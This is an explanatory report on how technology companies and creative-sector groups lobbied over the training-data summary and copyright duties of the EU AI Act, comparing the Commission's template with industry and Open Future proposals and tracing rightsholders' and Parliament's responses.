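# Lobbying by technology companies and the creative sector over training-data disclosure under the EU AI Act

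## What does Article 53 make AI companies disclose?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Article 53 lists the duties of a provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. Two of those duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used to train the model (the "public summary"). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both.

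Technology companies and creative organisations have lobbied hard over these duties, especially the summary. The companies argued that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers argued that they cannot enforce their rights without knowing what a company copied. Much of the dispute is about the fields in the template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025, which every public summary must follow.

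### The copyright policy and the opt-out

Article 53(1)(c), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights, such as those of performers and record producers. The policy must in particular enable them to identify and comply with any "reservation of rights" under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive.

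To train a model, a company first downloads and stores copies of texts, pictures or recordings. EU law requires the rightsholder's permission to copy a protected work unless an exception applies. One exception, Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

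The exception does not apply where the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use of the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is freely available online. Rightsholders commonly express this reservation, or opt-out, through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. A provider may copy a lawfully accessible work for free unless the rightsholder has opted out, in which case the provider needs a licence.

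Some rightsholders argued that the 2019 exception does not cover AI training, since the directive predates ChatGPT. In a December 2023 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, the policy researcher Paul Keller argued that the cross-reference in the AI Act should end that discussion. The question has since reached the EU's Court of Justice in a suit by Like Company over Google's Gemini chatbot. It is the first generative AI case to come before the Court, according to McDermott (2026) in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges on the case, read the exception as covering copies made for training, but his view does not bind the Court.

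Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If his reading of the exception prevails, the opt-out will be rightsholders' main protection against unlicensed training in the EU, but it will be of little use to those who cannot find out whether a provider ignored it. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* explained in 2023 that calls for a transparency rule grew out of this problem.

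Article 53(1)(c) does not require a provider to publish its copyright policy. Many providers have committed to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 with a chapter on copyright. According to a recital that Keller quoted, the duty to have a policy applies to everyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. Keller doubted whether such a rule would be legally feasible or effective.

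### From copyrighted data to all content

The summary duty began in the European Parliament, which on 14 June 2023 adopted amendments to the Commission's proposal for the Act. Amendment 399 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) proposed a new Article 28b on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The article would have required providers of such models for generative AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

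The 2023 post on the Wolters Kluwer blog called an earlier wording "impossible to comply with". Copyright arises without registration, so a company that has collected billions of web pages has no register to check them against. Keller made a related objection to Parliament's text, which would have required providers to separate protected material from public-domain material and report on each by a different standard. He called this unworkable.

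Parliament's version of the disclosure duty covered the use of protected works, but Parliament, the member states and the Commission dropped the reference to copyright in their December 2023 deal. Article 53(1)(d) now requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", whatever the legal status of that content, and providers must follow the AI Office's template. The wider duty helps rightsholders because a company cannot omit a source by claiming it was free of copyright. The change also disadvantages them because providers need not say which material was protected.

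The duty has few exemptions. Article 53(2) exempts providers of many open-source models from the Act's technical documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

### What Recital 107 says to each side

The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed", as the law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* points out. Recital 107 comes closest to a definition. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain its purpose and guide its interpretation but do not create duties of their own. The European Commission reprinted Recital 107 in full in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

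According to the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A publisher can stress the words "generally comprehensive", and a technology company "instead of technically detailed". The summary is meant to help those with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights", while taking into account the need to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information". It could, for example, list the main data collections and give a "narrative explanation" of other sources.

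Both sides can therefore cite the recital, though its examples favour the companies. A list of main collections and a narrative would be a modest disclosure, and nothing in the recital suggests a list of individual works. The wording also became slightly weaker during drafting, from "comprehensive in its scope" in the compromise text that Keller quoted in December 2023 to "*generally* comprehensive" in the adopted recital. Keller welcomed the recital and thought it had largely answered the worry that providers would have to disclose too much. He also thought high-level descriptions would be enough for outsiders to judge whether a company had lawful access to its sources. That was optimistic, because what outsiders can judge depends heavily on which sources a provider has to name.

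### How the Commission drafted the template

The AI Office consulted the public from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. It then drafted the template and invited written comments from those helping to draft the Code of Practice. The final version takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. The AI Office also discussed the draft with a subgroup of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and with a working group of the European Parliament.

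The Commission published the template nine days before the duty took effect and calls it a "common minimal baseline". Providers must use it but may disclose more, and nearly every subsection ends with an optional box for additional information.

Providers need not disclose the specific works they trained on. The European Commission chose this narrower reading because, in its view, disclosing them would go beyond a "summary" and would be "technically detailed". In its notice, the Commission describes this as a balance between the rights of those affected and the protection of trade secrets, with more detail required for some kinds of source than for others.

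The summary has to cover every stage of training, from pre-training on large collections to fine-tuning and alignment, which shape a model's behaviour. It does not have to cover documents that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. This is a gap for news publishers. The part of the Like Company case that Szpunar considered relevant, not hypothetical, concerned this kind of fetching.

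### Part one: general information

The first part identifies the provider and the model. A provider outside the EU also names its authorised representative in the Union. A provider that has modified another general-purpose model names the original, links to its summary if one exists, and describes only the content used for the modification.

The provider then estimates the size of the training data for each modality (text, image, audio, video) by ticking one of three ranges. Text is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

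| Modality | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

These ranges are very wide. The largest text collection in the middle range is ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and a provider with 11 trillion tokens reports the same range as one with 100 trillion. The figures refer to the data after filtering. They combine all sources, so nobody can work out how much of a model's text came from, say, books or news sites. The European Commission deliberately left out the exact mix of sources.

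For each modality, the provider also describes in general terms the types of content, such as fiction, press publications or source code. It gives the month it last collected data, states whether it continues to train the model on new data, and describes the languages covered. It has to describe other characteristics, such as the regional make-up of the data, only if the information is readily available and relevant.

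### Part two: where the data came from

The second part matters most to rightsholders. It has six categories, and the amount of detail varies a great deal between them.

Publicly available datasets are ready-made collections that anyone can download for free, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A provider must name and link to each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the publicly available data the provider used in any one modality, so at most 33 datasets per modality can qualify. Providers measure this after filtering and may not split a dataset to get under the limit. They need only describe smaller datasets in general terms, and the description "could include" whether the datasets contain copyright-protected content. Rightsholders can search a named dataset for their work, but a provider that used only part of it need only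 explain its general approach to choosing that part.

Private datasets fall into two groups. For material licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives, the provider ticks "yes" and marks the modalities. It does not name the licensor or the price because, the Commission says, the rightsholders are parties to the contract and already know about it. For other private datasets, such as those bought from a data broker, the provider lists the main ones by name only "if publicly known". It can leave the others unnamed and give a general description of their content, even though outsiders have no other way of finding out what they are.

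Data scraped from the internet by the provider, or on its behalf, requires the fullest account. The provider has to give:

- the names and purposes of its crawlers, and the months in which they collected data;
- a general description of how the crawlers behave, for example whether they respect robots.txt, paywalls and password protection;
- a comprehensive description of the content and of the kinds of website, such as news sites, blogs, forums or streaming platforms;
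- a list of the "most relevant" domain names.

The most specific disclosure in the template is a list of the top 10% of all scraped domain names, ranked by the size of the content taken from each. The list represents the different modalities.

In an example with invented numbers, a large provider scrapes two million domains, trains on content from all of them, and publishes the names of the top 200,000 by volume. An illustrator has a small site under her own name with sixty drawings on it. Online shops, news archives and picture hosts take up the top of the ranking, so her site is probably among the 1.8 million that the provider does not list. She cannot tell from its absence whether the provider copied all sixty drawings or never visited the site. If she also posts her work on a big portfolio platform, she may well find that platform on the list. But the list gives only domain names, such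 as "example.com", so she still cannot tell whether the provider took her pictures or only other people's.

The rule measures coverage by the amount of content, and 10% of the domain names may account for most of what the provider scraped because large sites hold so much more than small ones. But those names cover a much smaller share of site owners. A newspaper group has a good chance of finding its domain listed, while most people with personal websites do not.

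Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, have a lighter rule. Under the template, they list either the "top 5% of all domain names" or 1,000 names, "whichever is lower". Five percent of 20,000 is 1,000, so a company that scraped more than 20,000 domains lists only 1,000 of them. If the provider in the example were a small company, it would publish 1,000 names out of two million.

For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site and trained on protected content from it. This would solve the illustrator's problem, at least for her own site.

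The remaining three categories are user data, synthetic data and other sources. For user data, the provider states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, which it describes in general terms. For synthetic data, which is output from one AI model used to train another, the provider names the general-purpose models it used if they are on the market. If it used an unreleased model of its own, it has to describe that model, including its training data in general terms where rightsholders may need to know. The European Commission added this requirement to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by passing protected content through an intermediate model. "Other sources" covers everything else, including offline material the provider digitised itself. A company that scans printed books would report them here, in a narrative description with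 no list of titles.

### Part three: how the provider processed the data

In the third part, the provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes what it did, before and during data collection, to respect opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. The description includes which opt-out protocols the provider honours and, if it obtained datasets from others, which protocols those suppliers honoured. This part connects the public summary to the copyright policy. For many rightsholders it may be more useful than the domain list, because an author who used a particular protocol can see whether the company claims to recognise it.

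The provider also describes in general terms how it removes illegal content from the data, for example with blacklists, keywords or automated classifiers. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Again, the provider need not reveal internal practices or trade secrets.

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but under Recital 108 of the AI Act it does not assess copyright compliance work by work. A rightsholder who suspects infringement has to go to court or mediation with whatever evidence the summary provides.

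### Dates and fines

A provider must publish the summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model, no later than the day it places the model on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data that would change the summary, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The duty to publish a summary has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the AI Office could not penalise providers for a poor or missing summary during the first year. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve,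 but they must state and justify each gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed several other rules but did not change the summary duty or these dates.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response.

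## Why did technology companies invoke trade secrets, and how far did the argument get them?

The AI Act left the amount of detail in the public summary to a template that the AI Office had yet to draft, so both sides lobbied the office from mid-2024. The office took written comments on a preliminary version of the template until 31 January 2025. The European Commission took comments from 111 stakeholders into account, but does not name them or say how many came from each side.

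The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association active in Brussels and Washington whose members include some of the world's leading AI developers. It publicly demanded protection for providers' trade secrets, writing in a position paper that they "need to be safeguarded at all costs". Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for openness about training data, quoted and attacked the phrase in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). In January 2025 CCIA published its own template, which it hoped would influence the Commission's.

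### What the companies feared losing

AI companies used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3, but nothing comparable for GPT-4. According to *EU Training Data Transparency*, by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a list of the 20 largest web domains in one of its datasets in 2021. The later secrecy is consistent with the companies' account that the information became worth hiding once rivals were building similar products. *Sufficiently detailed?*, a policy brief by Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) for Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as an open admission that a company withholds such details partly for competitive advantage.

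xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made the case at length in an American lawsuit, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A model is only as good as its data, xAI argued, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their rivals do not use. It gave the example of legal texts. Many developers will think of the courts' own websites, but fewer will think of the legal site Justia or the US Government Publishing Office, and a company that does may end up with a better model. If it had to publish its sources, competitors would collect whatever they were missing.

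xAI claimed the same protection for the mixture of its data, the amount, and the methods it uses to clean and refine them. The claim about the mixture is the most convincing. A company finds a good balance of, say, code, books and web pages by training and testing many versions of a model, and a rival who could simply read the answer would save much of that cost. The claim about the amount is weaker, at least against a rule that only requires a very broad range.

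Much of the training data is on the open web, where rivals can find it too. xAI's lawyers answered that objection by citing an American ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* (Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal, 2025) reports that industry groups in Europe have warned more loosely that detailed summaries would hand competitors "the keys to the kingdom". It also reports that smaller companies have a separate complaint about the cost of preparing any summary.

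Potential claimants can also use a published list of sources to work out where to look. Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding that, and Warso and colleagues accused them of using opacity to escape both scrutiny and competition. But fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for leaving something out of the summary, because under Recital 107 the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights.

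### Is a list of sources a trade secret?

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps. AI companies clearly take such steps to protect information about their data, but Open Future doubted that much of what goes into a summary meets the other two conditions. It argued that anyone can download datasets from public repositories, that many companies filter their data with open-source tools, and that a summary would not allow a rival to reconstruct the data. Open Future therefore wanted providers to justify secrecy separately for each category of information, rather than use trade secrets as a "blanket excuse".

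That is a good answer to CCIA's "at all costs", but it treats public data too simply. The fact that a company trained on a particular part of Common Crawl may be secret even though Common Crawl itself is public. The directive's definition allows for this, because the way someone has combined well-known components can itself be secret.

How well the trade-secret argument works depends on the item:

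- The names of large public datasets are weak candidates, because developers throughout the field already know and use them.
- A long list of scraped domains has a better claim. A site's owner can often see a company's crawler in the server logs, but only the company can see the whole list.
- Exact proportions and filtering thresholds have the best claim, since they record what the company learned from its own experiments.

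Open Future pointed out that Article 1(2)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive allows EU or national law to require the disclosure of even genuine trade secrets in the public interest. The AI Act tells the Commission to take "due account" of trade secrets, which means it must consider them but can still require disclosure.

The Commission weighed the competing interests itself when it chose the template's fields, and the template has no general exemption that would let a provider leave a required field blank by citing a trade secret. This differs from Bonadio and colleagues' description of Recital 107 as giving companies a trade-secret defence for withholding details.

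A company can also disclose information in confidence without losing the secret. Under the AI Act, providers must give the AI Office information about their datasets and training methods on request, and Warso and colleagues note that this information is not for publication. Companies can reasonably ask why the public needs information that the regulator can already get. But the AI Office does not check individual works, and rightsholders, who would have to bring any copyright claim, never see what it receives.

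xAI cited protective orders in American cases, including a suit against OpenAI, as evidence that judges treat training data as a trade secret. Such orders typically let the other side's lawyers examine material if they keep it confidential, so they also show that training data can be scrutinised without being published. But rightsholders get that access only after suing, and they need the summary earlier, to decide whether a suit is worthwhile.

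### The challenge to California's law

xAI's motion concerned Assembly Bill 2013, a California law that since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on at least twelve topics. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, PPC Land (2026) reported, but found that xAI had written about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI came closer with its free-speech claim, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" of success. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to reverse the decision. The court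 had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The ruling is preliminary and rests on American law, but the judge, much like Open Future, objected that a company has to specify what is secret. This requirement is awkward for companies because they can hardly prove in public that a source is unique without naming it, though courts can take such evidence under seal.

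OpenAI and Anthropic have shown how little a company may disclose when a law does not define the level of detail. Both covered all twelve topics in California's law without naming any dataset or source, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). They used broad categories such as publicly available information and data from third-party partners. The Commission could prevent this in the EU through its choice of template fields, so both sides tried to write the template themselves.

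### Two proposals for the template

CCIA launched its template on 14 January 2025. As it explained in *AI Transparency* (2025), a company would disclose the types of data it used, "ranging from podcasts to books", and its main sources, such as open-access archives, large public datasets or scraped public websites. The company would also explain how it selected the data and used them in training. CCIA based the template on eight principles. The first was that transparency must not compromise model safety, or the trade secrets and confidential business information of providers and third parties. CCIA also urged the EU to align its rules with international approaches.

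The announcement mentions neither a list of domains nor percentages. A provider could apparently meet its description by stating that it had scraped public websites, without naming any. A rightsholder would learn almost nothing from that, because nearly every large provider could say the same.

Open Future and Mozilla had published a much more demanding proposal in June 2024. Paul Keller, who in 2023 had expected high-level descriptions to be enough, was one of its three authors. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), published that September, revised the proposal after a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society.

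Under the blueprint, a provider would list every dataset, with its name, owner or curator, size and share of all the training data. For scraped content, it would name its crawlers, explain how they chose links, and publish a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality. For licensed content, it would disclose the source and whether the licence was exclusive. It would also explain how it filtered the data, including the metrics used for its cut-off points, and how it recruited any crowdworkers who labelled the data.

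Warso and colleagues did not ask for a list of individual works. Much of the extra detail they sought would help researchers, privacy campaigners and anti-discrimination bodies more than authors. A filtering metric, for example, would be of little use to an illustrator looking for her drawings but might be very useful to a competitor. The information their blueprint requests on shares and filtering has the best claim to be a trade secret, and the request is hard to reconcile with a recital that calls for a summary that is not "technically detailed".

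Two of Open Future's arguments are also in tension. It doubted that competitors would gain much from some of this information, but it argued that knowing more about sources would help start-ups find and license high-quality data. If the information is useful to start-ups, it probably has commercial value to an incumbent's other rivals too. Open Future can still defend disclosure as good for competition, as Warso and colleagues did, but that is a reason to override a trade secret rather than to deny that one exists.

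### How the Commission struck the balance

In its July 2025 notice, the European Commission says it requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". It wanted to keep confidential any commercially sensitive information about where training data came from and exactly how providers select and train on it. The template therefore requires more detail about public datasets, whose contents anyone can already see, than about private ones.

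Some of the template's limits are easier to justify than others. Leaving out the exact mix of data protects the information with the strongest claim to secrecy and does little harm to most rightsholders. The Commission asks little about licensed data because licensors know what they have licensed. That reasoning works for a publisher that signed a contract, but less well for an author whose publisher or collecting society signed it. The rule that providers must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known is the hardest to defend, because a company that has kept its suppliers secret has less to disclose than one that has been open about them.

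The Commission does not test any field against the legal definition of a trade secret. Where the notice explains that providers report only broad size ranges, a footnote reads "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach" but cites no case, though the drafters evidently meant to add one.

### The three templates compared

| | CCIA, as announced | Warso and colleagues, for Open Future and Mozilla | European Commission, final version |
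|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Main sources, such as large public datasets | Every dataset, with name and link | Name and link for those above 3% of public data in a modality; general description of the rest |
| Scraped websites | States that scraping is a source; no domain list mentioned | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains per modality | Top 10% of all domains, unweighted; fewer for small companies |
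| Licensed data | Not mentioned | Source, licence and whether it is exclusive | Yes or no, and the modalities |
| Other private datasets | Not mentioned | Source and any licence | Names only if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Size and mix | Not mentioned | Total size and the share of each dataset | One of three ranges per modality; no mix |
| Selection and filtering | Explanation of how the company selected and used data | Methods, metrics and reasons | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content, in general terms |
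| Individual works | Not mentioned | No list | No list |

The companies did well on licensing, private datasets and the mix of training data, where the final template requires far less than Open Future and Mozilla's blueprint. They did worse on scraping, where the template includes a domain list unlike anything in CCIA's announcement, and the Commission required more domain names than Open Future and Mozilla had asked for.

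The public dataset FineWeb has content from about 4 million domains. A large provider whose own crawl covered as many would have to list 400,000 of them under the final template. The blueprint would have required between 100,000 and 200,000 for each modality, depending on which limit applied, but it would also have required weights showing how much each domain contributed.

A short list of domains can still cover a sizeable share of a dataset. According to Hugging Face, the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb account for 13% of its pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. Hugging Face's contributor to the blueprint defended such lists as easy to produce and informative. A small company with a similar crawl would name only 1,000 domains, leaving 87% of the pages unaccounted for.

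None of this proves that CCIA's lobbying caused the outcome. Recital 107 already pointed towards modest disclosure, so the Commission could have reached most of the same limits from the recital alone. Jones Day's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* (2025) records that the Commission unveiled its preliminary template on 17 January 2025, only three days after CCIA launched its own. That timing counts against a large role for CCIA's template, though not for its earlier position paper.

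The influence of those who wanted more disclosure is also uncertain. In its notice, the Commission justifies the summary on grounds of copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, cultural diversity, scientific research, consumer protection and competition. Warso and colleagues had given the same reasons a year earlier. They may have persuaded the Commission to take a broad view of whom the summary serves, but officials could have compiled the list themselves because all these interests have a basis in existing EU law.

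Changes between the preliminary and final versions of the template would be better evidence of late lobbying, but the known changes are small. Slaughter and May described the January version as requiring larger providers to list the top 10% of domains for each modality, and to give collection periods for the main public datasets. In July the Commission instead required one list that represents all modalities, and collection dates only where a provider cannot link to the dataset. Both changes make the template easier to complete. They may be concessions to industry, or just an attempt to produce the "simple" template that Recital 107 calls for.

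## Why did rightsholders call the rules too weak, and what have they asked for since?

On 30 July 2025, six days after the European Commission published its template, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it. IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, published their statement as *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The organisations also rejected the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and called the claim that the template provides sufficient transparency "simply untrue".

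Most of the July signatories had already protested together on 28 March 2025, over the third draft of the Code. Their March statement, *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), had 39 signatories, all of whom signed again in July, when the European Music Managers Alliance joined.

The coalition covers nearly every creative trade. By their own figures, the European Writers' Council represents over 250,000 authors, the European Federation of Journalists over 296,000 journalists, and the performers' group AEPO-ARTIS more than 650,000 musicians, actors and dancers. IFPI has some 8,000 members, and the Federation of European Publishers represents 31 national associations. Some of these groups, such as actors' unions and film producers, normally bargain against each other. They agree that AI companies should ask permission before using protected works,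 but neither statement deals with how they would share any licence fees.

In July the coalition asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and asked Parliament and the member states to challenge how the Commission had handled it. It did not go through the template field by field or propose a replacement. Its specific objections are in the March statement, and most concern the Code.

### The Code's copyright chapter

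The Code gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter deals with the duty to have a copyright policy. In the final version of July 2025, a signatory commits to:

- write and apply a copyright policy, and preferably publish a summary of it;
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling the web, and leave out websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
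- follow robots.txt, along with other machine-readable opt-outs that are formal standards or in wide and agreed use;
- take technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms;
- name a contact for rightsholders, and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time.

Rightsholders wanted the Code to start from the principle that a company needs permission to use their work. The chair and vice-chair of the copyright section wrote in an introductory note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had kept the core of earlier drafts but made it simpler and clearer. The coalition thought they had weakened it again and concluded that no Code would be better. It complained that in several places the draft committed companies only to "reasonable efforts" to comply with a law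 they have to obey anyway.

The coalition also objected that robots.txt was the only opt-out providers had to recognise. Only the owner of a website can edit that file. A novelist whose publisher or bookseller hosts an extract from her book therefore depends on that company to opt out for her, and she has no control over a site that posts the book illegally. The final Code recognises other methods, but only if they are standardised or generally accepted.

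Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* made the most concrete objection, which concerned pirate sites. The Swedish rights group pointed out that companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one, and that court proceedings take a long time. The final Code kept this approach, which gives companies a clear rule, since they cannot investigate every website themselves. But the text and data mining exception applies only to works that a company can lawfully access, whether or not a site is on an official list, so a signatory could follow the Code on this point and still infringe copyright.

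The final version of the chapter was better for rightsholders on complaints but worse on datasets that companies obtain from others. The coalition had objected that the draft let rightsholders lodge complaints without requiring companies to resolve them, and signatories now commit to act on them. In March the coalition also accused the drafters of watering down the checks that providers should make on datasets obtained from others, and the final version has no separate measure on such datasets. This is a large omission, because a company can get much of its training data from collections that someone else scraped.

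When asked about the March statement, the Commission said that the Code was a compromise and that it would review the final draft before deciding whether to approve it (Fortune, 2025). In contrast to the rightsholders, *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, called the same draft "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright.

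Most of the large Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright part an overreach. Both companies still have to comply with Article 53 and show in some other way that they do.

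### How could an author prove that a company used her work?

The coalition's central complaint is about evidence. A copyright claimant normally has to prove that the defendant copied her work, but in AI training the copying happens on the provider's own computers, where she cannot see it.

A novelist can look for evidence in a model's output. A chatbot that recites three pages of her novel has almost certainly trained on a copy or retrieved one. If it only summarises the plot, it may have learned it from reviews. Companies work to prevent recitation, and signatories of the Code have promised to do so. These safeguards against infringing output also remove some of the evidence of what the model was trained on.

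The public summary will not settle the matter either, since it names no individual works and leaves out most small websites.

An author who suspects that a company copied her work could ask a court to make the company open its records. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets a court order a defendant to produce evidence, but the claimant must first present whatever evidence is reasonably available to support her claim, and a suspicion alone may not be enough. Even if she proves copying, the company may be able to rely on the text and data mining exception.

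The Commission answers that the Act requires only a summary and does not require the AI Office to check training data work by work. That is a fair reading of the law, so part of the coalition's objection is to the Act that Parliament and the member states passed. But the summary is meant to help authors enforce their rights, and it gives an author in this position little of that help.

The Commission's recommendation that providers answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains could fill some of the gap. A company with proper crawling records could look up one domain quickly, and a single answer would reveal very little to competitors. However, replying is voluntary, and a provider that answers "yes" may be providing evidence to someone who wants to sue it, so the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to reply. Because the questions are about domains, the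 mechanism also helps an illustrator with her own website more than a songwriter whose lyrics appear on hundreds of sites run by other people.

The Commission may have had little choice but to make answering individual enquiries voluntary, since Article 53(1)(d) provides only for a published summary. The coalition said in March that meaningful disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort", but it gave no estimate of the cost. The claim is plausible for domain names but much less so for a full list of works, because there is no copyright register.

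### Open Future's different complaint

The think tank Open Future published Zuzanna Warso's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) on the same day as the coalition's July statement. It also criticised the rules, but was more favourable to the Commission. Warso credited Open Future's work with Mozilla for the list of interests in the Commission's notice, the coverage of every training stage and the categories of data sources. She objected that the Commission had then watered down the detail.

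Copyright was only part of her concern. She argued that because providers only have to describe their filtering in general terms, researchers who study gender bias cannot tell whether a company balanced its data, and people cannot check whether it anonymised their social media posts. An itemised list of copyrighted works would not show either of these things. Open Future wants information about how companies build and process their datasets, while the coalition mainly wants evidence that would support a licence fee or a lawsuit.

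Warso's most useful point for rightsholders was her warning that companies could rank domains by whichever measure discloses least. The Commission requires one domain list that is "representative" of all types of content, but does not explain how to compare them. If a company ranks domains by file size, video sites could crowd out news sites, since a few minutes of video take up more storage than thousands of articles. If it uses some other measure, text could crowd out pictures. Separate lists for text, images and video would prevent this without requiring anyone to identify individual works.

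Warso also worried that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline for models already on the market. She blamed the outcome on "strong industry lobbying", but did not show which changes the lobbying had caused.

### Parliament and the presumption of use

The coalition had asked the European Parliament to intervene, and on 10 March 2026 Parliament did so with a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament accepted that AI companies had widely violated copyright, but it did not accept all of the coalition's figures. It counted around 8 million jobs in the cultural and creative sector, while the coalition had claimed nearly 17 million for the creative sectors and "copyright intensive industries" together.

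The resolution is not binding. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it "calls on" the Commission to do so, and the Commission may decline.

Parliament went much further than the template, writing that transparency "must consist of an itemised list" of every piece of copyright-protected content used for training. But this demand appears only in the recitals, where Parliament sets out its reasoning. In its numbered requests to the Commission, it asked for documentation of sources to go to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), and for further work on the template. It envisaged the EUIPO telling rightsholders when a company had used their content.

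Using the EUIPO as an intermediary could ease the conflict over trade secrets, because a company could give it a detailed list of the content it used without showing the list to competitors. Parliament stated in a recital that merely identifying the third-party content a company used does not reveal a trade secret, but it still asked the Commission in its requests to take due account of trade secrets.

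Its other main proposal was a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not fully met its transparency obligations, a court would assume that it had used the claimant's work unless the provider proved otherwise. A provider that lost would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. An author who only suspected that her work had been used would no longer need access to the provider's records to start a case, and the provider would have a good reason to search them.

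The best argument for the presumption is that the company has the data, so it can search for a novel far more easily than the novelist can. It would need to search only for works in dispute, whereas an itemised list would require it to identify every protected work in advance, including millions that nobody will ever sue over.

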